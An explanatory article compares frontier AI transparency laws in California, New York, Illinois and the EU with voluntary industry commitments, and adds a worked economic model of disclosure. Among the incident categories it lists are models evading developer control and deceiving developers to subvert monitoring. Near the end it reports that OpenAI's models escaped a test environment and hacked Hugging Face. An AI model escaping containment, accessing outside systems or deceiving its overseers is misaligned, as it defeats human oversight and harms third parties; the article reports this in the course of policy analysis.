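# Mandatory transparency reporting and voluntary commitments in frontier AI governance

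## What the pledges promise and what the laws require

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, public promises and oversight bodies that apply to the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, manage the risks and disclose what they find. These promises are voluntary commitments, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have since turned parts of them into reporting duties, under which a company must publish certain information or file it with an authority, and can face a penalty if it doesn't.

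Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that a company can drop a voluntary pledge once it becomes inconvenient. Critics answer that mandatory reports burden proprietary work because they are costly to prepare and competitors may learn from them. The state laws mostly require the kinds of documents that the leading companies had already begun to publish, so the gap between the pledges and the legal duties is narrower than this debate can make it seem.

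### Frontier models and the companies that train them

Legislators single out the models that worry them by the amount of computation used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, through arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text of California's law. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 30,000 such chips working together would need about 39 days.

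The count also includes computing that the developer later uses for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial changes, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it afterwards. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth as high, at 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk". A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

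A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations. All three states use this threshold. The EU's systemic-risk duties do not depend on revenue.

Developers also have to report on only a narrow set of risks. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a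 way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares. The laws do not cover a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one user after another, however many people are affected.

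### The safety framework, the transparency report and the incident report

A safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws, is a developer's written policy on severe risks. California requires large frontier developers to cover ten subjects in it. The most important is how the company defines and tests for the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses these thresholds itself. Other subjects include the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

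A transparency report accompanies a particular model. Companies were already issuing these reports as "model cards" or "system cards", and the state laws accept those if they contain the required information. For a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, that information would fit on one page: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The law requires only summaries, so the developer does not have to publish the underlying test reports.

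The report is due when the company deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, and neither does running it only for the company's own staff. The states added a fourth document to cover internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use.

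An incident report tells the authorities that something has gone wrong. It can be very short, with the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a plain description and a note on whether internal use was involved. The definition of a "critical safety incident" does most of the work here. It covers

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
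- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois adopted these four categories almost word for word. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and no one was harmed, the theft alone would not oblige the company to report to any of the three states. The EU's Code of Practice, discussed below, counts the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to make a first report.

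### From a bare promise to an audited duty

Voluntary and mandatory are the two ends of a range, and existing instruments occupy several points along it.

The White House commitments of July 2023 come closest to a bare promise. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. But they did not have to report to anyone on whether they had kept these commitments, and the text set no format or deadline. Much of the pledge applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

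At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, though a company that missed the deadline faced only criticism. The framework had to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they were implementing the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

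In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participating companies answer a shared questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Companies are easier to compare this way than through free-form frameworks, but each company still chooses whether to take part and how much to disclose.

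California's SB 53 makes the same kind of document a legal requirement but leaves its content largely to the developer. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for a false statement, a missing document or a failure to follow the framework. As the text reads, a developer could comply by writing an undemanding framework that covers all ten subjects and following it. It could also loosen a demanding framework, provided it publishes the change and a reason.

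In the EU, public authorities have more say over the content. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out what this involves. Signatories have to consider four risks in every case (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation), define risk tiers, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this by other means. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to take measures,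 including withdrawing the model from the market.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of California's text and also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

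These audits check the company's compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as safety audits of frontier models, but no provision requires the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. The deadline for incident reports is in a different section, so the audit covers incidents only to the extent that the company's framework does.

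These six instruments do not quite fit on a single scale, because they differ both in who decides what the document must contain and in who checks it. The EU goes furthest on content. Illinois goes furthest on third-party checking, but leaves the content to the developer almost as freely as California does. New York falls somewhere in between. Morrison Foerster considers the New York and California frameworks identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the lists of subjects do match. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York act also authorizes a state office to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements. If the office uses that power, New York could move towards the European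 model without a new statute.

### How the state laws came about

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond what any of the three states has now enacted. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor each year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which none of the current state laws does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous.

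Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to implement the report's recommendations. Staff of the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch, relying on transparency to secure safety and accountability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the measure adopts key elements of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

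The legislature explained why it went beyond pledges in the act's opening findings. It found that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's lawmakers later adopted nearly the same sentence. The justification is fairly limited, because it rests on uneven reporting across the industry and not on any claim that the leading companies had broken their pledges.

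New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished legislating, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The bill she received was stricter than the law that will take effect. It provided for annual safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul objected that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

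Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, replacing the original article with a text modelled on California's. When she signed the original law in December, she spoke of a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states in her office's statement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the same statement, Assemblymember Alex Bores claimed that New York now had the strongest AI transparency law in the country, going beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Both descriptions are partly accurate. The definitions and the published documents follow California, but New York added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a dedicated office with the power to make rules, and a higher penalty for repeat violations.

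Illinois enacted the third of these statutes, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster says Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, while some other accounts give the 7th. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that he signed it on a Monday, which fits the 6th. The three statutes share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template.

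### The four sets of rules compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents owed** | All frontier developers: transparency report, incident reports. Large ones also: framework, risk summaries in the transparency report, internal-use summaries | As in California. Large developers also file a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | As in California. Large developers also file a yearly disclosure statement and publish a yearly audit report | Act: technical documentation, public summary of training content, notice that a model meets the systemic-risk test, serious-incident reports. Code: framework and a report on each model |
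| **Incident deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| **Reader** | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents, internal use and registration | Public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General for incidents and audits | Mainly the AI Office; the public receives some summaries |
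| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

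The incident deadlines differ in length and in when the clock starts. California counts from the discovery of the incident. Under Hochul's December statement, New York would have counted from when a company determines that an incident occurred, which could have let companies delay the deadline somewhat by keeping an investigation open. The final text mostly prevents this, because the 72 hours also begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, therefore warns companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. In all three states, the 24-hour notice applies only when someone's life or physical safety is at imminent risk, and it goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, which may well be the police.

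In practice, the public can read the frameworks and transparency reports but little else. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The public will get anonymized, aggregated accounts of the incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Developers can also redact what they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or security.

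Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalties in the three state laws apply only to large developers. This makes the smaller developers' duties closer to a pledge than the wording suggests. For large developers, a single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation would be $1 million in each of the three states, compared with a European maximum of $600 million. The state figures apply per violation, so a company that failed in several ways could owe several penalties, and public exposure would also hurt it. Even so, the state maximums seem unlikely to have much influence on the largest developers' decisions.

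New York and Illinois have separate penalties for breaking their registration rules. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The Senate-passed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same daily penalty for Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the larger fines in the enacted Illinois law have the maximums shown in the table. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for those larger fines, and New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts.

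Illinois delays the framework and audit requirements until 2028. The statute sets no separate date for the transparency report, the incident report, the internal-use summaries and the disclosure statement, so those begin when the act takes effect, on 1 January 2027. In the first year, a large developer therefore has to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, since a company of that size will normally already have a framework for California and New York. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which neither of the other states does and which could make reports from different companies easier to compare.

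All three states allow compliance with federal rules to satisfy some or all of their own requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's incident rules. New York has a similar clause but still requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. The Illinois clause is broader, since following a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole act, but it is harder to use because the federal rule must include independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

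At the start of December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months and the AI Office has held its enforcement powers for four, while the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect. To prepare, New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened a registration portal, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Under current guidance from the Department of Financial Services, internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The governor has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Large developers operating in the state, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to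 register.

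## The case for compulsory reporting

The leading developers were already publishing most of what California, New York and Illinois now require, so supporters of compulsory reporting have to explain what a legal duty adds. They argue that competition puts pressure on voluntary commitments, that companies can easily rewrite their own pledges, that some companies never made any, that reports are hard to compare, and that the government needs evidence. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader could accept some and reject others.

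### Disclosing alone

Suppose one company publishes the results of its tests for biological-weapons risk and its rival publishes nothing. The first company has paid for the report, may have delayed a release to finish it, and has given journalists and competitors information about its model that the rival has not disclosed about its own. If customers buy whichever model writes better software, the first company gets nothing in return. A law that makes both companies publish removes this disadvantage.

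Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete (Anthropic, 2025).

The argument depends on disclosure being burdensome enough to affect what a company does, but its advocates sometimes suggest that it isn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had managed disclosure while staying profitable and growing fast, and that other large companies could do the same, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, which makes it fairly inexpensive to share. If so, competition can't yet be doing much to discourage disclosure. The burden may be light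 today and grow as test results become more alarming, as Anthropic's phrase "growing incentives" suggests. That would reconcile the two claims, but the argument would then be mainly a prediction about future pressure.

### Why silence persists: a worked example

A company with good safety practices may not need a law to make it talk about them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily. Dranove and Jin (2010) describe this process, which economists call unraveling, in their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The best firm discloses to set itself apart. Buyers then think less of the firms that are still silent, so the second-best firm discloses too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. If unraveling worked for frontier AI, readers could treat silence as a sign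 of poor safety, and a duty to report would be redundant.

Unraveling requires disclosure to be free or nearly free. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a disclosure cost to the model and found that firms below a certain quality then stay silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple version of this result that is easy to adapt to AI safety.

In a simple model of voluntary disclosure, companies' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each company knows its own quality and can either publish it truthfully, at a cost of c, or say nothing. Readers reward each company, through business or reputation, by an amount equal to the quality they believe it has. They assume that a silent company has the average quality of all silent companies.

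A company of quality q therefore gets q − c if it discloses. If every company below some cut-off t stays silent, the silent companies average t/2, and each of them gets that amount. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

Companies below 2c stay silent and the rest disclose. If the law made every company disclose, the silent ones would each have to pay c as well. They make up a fraction 2c of all companies, so the extra cost averages 2c² per company.

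| Cost of disclosing (c) | Companies that stay silent | Quality that readers assume for a silent company | Extra cost of a duty, averaged over all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.05 | The worst 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | The worst 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the cost of disclosure, c, is 0.2, a company of quality 0.3 would get 0.1 by disclosing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though it is safer than readers think. A company of quality 0.05 also gets 0.2 by staying silent, which is four times its actual quality. Once c reaches 0.5, even a perfect company does no better by disclosing than by staying silent and letting readers assume it is average.

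A cost does not always stop unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that full disclosure can survive as long as every firm, after paying the cost, is at least as well off as it would be if it paid nothing and the market thought it was the worst firm. A fixed cost of c fails this test in the example because every company of quality below c ends up with less than zero.

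The last column of the table helps with the problem in Amodei's remarks. A supporter of mandates can consistently believe that disclosure is cheap and that a duty to disclose is still worth having. If disclosure is cheap, few companies stay silent, so a duty changes little. But the duty also adds very little cost, and the companies it exposes are the least safe ones. The extra cost at c = 0.05 is a sixteenth of the extra cost at c = 0.2.

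However, the model explains only why silence persists, and doesn't show that the state should intervene. In the model, readers already judge the silent companies correctly on average, so a duty to report only shifts credit from the worst of them to the better ones, while all of them bear the cost of disclosure. Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's conclusion that mandatory disclosure is socially excessive when its cost is the only reason for silence. The case for a duty therefore depends on benefits that the model leaves out. Customers and governments may make better decisions once they can tell the companies apart, and companies may take more care if they know their results will become public. Smith adds that when the cost consists of what competitors learn, disclosure may also benefit others. For example, a safety method that one company would rather keep secret could help its rivals make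 their models safer.

### If readers do not reward safety

The example also assumes that readers fully reward safety. If they give a company credit for only a fraction w of its quality, the cut-off rises from 2c to 2c/w. At c = 0.2, the worst 40% of companies stay silent when w is 1, the worst 80% when w is 0.5, and all of them when w is 0.4 or less.

For frontier AI, w is probably low. The catastrophic risks covered by the state laws would mostly fall on people who are not the developer's customers. A business choosing between two coding assistants gains almost nothing if one of them is less useful to a bioterrorist. A low w makes voluntary disclosure rarer, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. But it also makes that duty less effective, because a company that publishes bad results will lose little business. Any pressure to improve would have to come from regulators, courts,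 employees or the press.

A reporting duty may still have some effect on the company that has to report. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives the example of rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles in the United States. To comply, carmakers had to measure the risk, so they could no longer claim not to know about it. They improved the measurements over time and adopted industry standards to address the risk.

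Carmakers had to take those measurements, but a developer may be silent because it never ran the test. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes Ronald Dye's 1985 finding that unraveling also stops when silence looks the same as ignorance. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that never tested its model for biological-weapons risk from one that tested it and disliked the result. A duty to publish all findings can make this worse. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that such duties may lead companies to investigate less, and give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. The state laws offer some protection, because they require a large developer to publish how it tests for dangerous capabilities and then to follow those procedures.

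### Pledges that change, and companies that never pledged

Companies can rewrite their own voluntary pledges. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposes legislation at the state, federal or international level, argues that one reason for a legal requirement is to stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as their models become more powerful. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". This argument would hold even if every company had kept its word so far, because it concerns what a company will do when an alarming test result threatens a profitable release.

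SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it does so openly, so a company willing to accept a week of bad press can still lower its standards. The case for compulsory reporting therefore assumes that having to announce the change will deter companies, or at least alert someone who can respond.

Legislation can also protect more whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing whistleblower protections concern violations of the law. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may therefore have no protection, since breaking a company policy is often legal. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework, so existing protections would apply to someone who exposed the lie. This seems one of the clearer advantages of a law over a pledge, and it doesn't depend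 on customers caring about safety.

Pledges also don't cover companies that don't sign them, and only sixteen companies joined the Seoul commitments. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, presents SB 53 as a way to turn such voluntary commitments into law, so that developers compete on equal terms and the whole industry is accountable. The worked example partly supports him. If companies with poor safety practices are the most likely to stay silent, a rule that covers them will reveal more than another pledge from companies that already publish.

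The argument depends on the law being able to reach these companies. The state laws' civil penalties don't apply to smaller developers, and a state would struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign developer with no business there. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, so he wants compatible international standards as well as American ones.

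### Reports that readers can compare

When companies choose what to report, outsiders can find it hard to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed to the public. The average score was 47% for disclosing their models' risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for disclosing the models' effects once in use. These figures predate the state laws and don't measure whether the companies' practices were safe.

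Two companies may be hard to compare even if both publish a great deal. One might report how often its model answered a set of dangerous biology questions correctly, while the other reports that a panel of experts found no serious cause for concern. Dranove and Jin regard standardization as a distinguishing feature of disclosure because it makes sellers' results comparable. American carmakers, for instance, measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency.

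Dangerous capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement, unlike fuel economy. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic opposes rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months. According to KQED, Amodei told reporters his company had similar concerns about the precise tests in SB 1047. SB 53 therefore lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds.

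Legislators can't have full comparability and full flexibility at once. Comparability is a good argument for a common template, such as the OECD's questionnaire or the EU's model reports, but a weaker one for the state laws as enacted, which standardize the list of subjects but little else. Standard measures would also create problems. Dranove and Jin cite research on published hospital ratings, which may have encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients to improve their scores.

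### Evidence for better rules

The California Report makes the most developed argument that governments need information before they can regulate well. It does not endorse any particular bill. It starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on AI, a review by 96 experts: governments may impose useless rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Bommasani and colleagues propose to reduce the dilemma with policies that generate evidence, including public reporting, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

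Under a proposed approach called "trust but verify", the government would draw on developers' expertise, because they know more than anyone else about their own models, but would also have independent reviewers check their claims.

Two historical cases show what can happen when governments don't require companies to disclose what they know about the harm their products cause. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the federal government first regulated cigarettes in 1966, it required only a one-line warning on the packet. Litigation eventually brought the companies' research to light, and the 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's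 researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

The tobacco case is a stronger argument for verification than for disclosure. A company that wanted to mislead the public could write a bland summary of its own research, and a law that required only summaries would not necessarily expose the deception. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. SB 53 adopts their recommendation on disclosure and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

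The usual objection is that disclosure can also expose trade secrets, weaken security and slow innovation. Bommasani and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that the industry has not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which more of one good thing necessarily means less of another. A company can publish what its competitors already know with little or no harm, and it can give more sensitive material to the government alone, provided that the government can keep it secure. This is plausible for much of what the state laws require, but harder to judge for the details of particular tests, because outsiders can't easily know what a competitor would learn from them.

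The argument from evidence also holds only if officials can understand the reports and have time to act on them. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that transparency could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments needed the power to block dangerous releases. If that is right, collecting evidence was a sufficient policy for only a very short time. In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard but that one month was too soon to judge its effectiveness, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

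### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI came to support mandates later than Anthropic. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also lobbied against SB 53. On 9 September 2026, Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and that democratically accountable standards should replace that system.

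Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities, which he says led OpenAI to support several California bills it had previously declined to endorse. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the call to a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers accessed outside systems during testing. In July, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

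One objection is that companies may support rules that suit them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. His example was OpenAI's request for California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models in development. To comply, newer companies must acquire the staff and systems that established ones already have. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

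The worked example makes the objection more precise. A company that already discloses pays c with or without a law, so a mandate costs it nothing, while every company that had been silent ends up worse off. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. A company in that position would have a commercial reason to support the law even if it cared nothing about safety, so its support is weak evidence that the law is good. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar, one of the California Report's co-leads, will join it as chief global affairs officer. Readers who give weight to the report's independence should know this, though it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the report.

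The moat argument is weaker against the current laws than against laws that might follow. The state laws already exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties, and Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Neither would burden a start-up much. Large rivals that publish little have more reason to complain, but supporters see making those companies publish as the purpose of the laws. Kimura himself accepts that a rule can both help OpenAI commercially and be needed for safety.

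A company's support for a rule is more informative when the rule would have hurt it. Lehane wants developers to notify an organization promptly in writing when a model under development or evaluation breaks through that organization's security and accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI would have had to send such a notice to Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI had already disclosed the attack when Lehane made the proposal, so supporting the rule was much less of a sacrifice than it would have been two months earlier.

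## The case for voluntary commitments

Most defenders of voluntary commitments object to particular kinds of AI law, such as state laws where they would prefer federal ones, or official rules on what a report must contain. Hardly any argue that AI companies should face no law at all. A good objection to licensing may therefore not apply to a requirement to publish a summary.

### The opposition to SB 53

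Several business associations opposed California's SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from 11 September. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

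Even in the first group, some associations accepted that government has a role. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told legislators that a single national law would work best. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Governor Newsom for a veto, arguing that rules this broad should be federal. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's complaint about SB 1047 a year earlier was more general. Its chief executive, Thomas (2024), warned of a "chilling effect" on responsible development.

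The Chamber of Progress came closest to rejecting publication itself. In a letter that California State Assembly staff reprinted in July 2025, it called the required reports "forced transparency" that went beyond reasonable accountability. The CalChamber coalition asked the state to accept existing model cards, with a high-level summary of the company's evaluations and any outside assessment. The law now requires something close to this.

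Legislators gave the opponents much of what they wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the changes as a response to opposition concerns, while Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
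| Safety framework | Describe each subject "in specific detail" | Describe how the company "approaches" each subject |
| Risk assessments of a new model | Publish the results and the reasoning behind them | Publish summaries; a system card can contain them |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Report every case | Report it if it results in death or injury |
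| Model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold for the first time | Report it as an incident | No incident report |
| False or misleading statements | No exception for honest mistakes | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

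The opponents did not get everything they asked for. In September, the CalChamber coalition was still asking that companies have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and be free to withhold confidential material without justifying each redaction.

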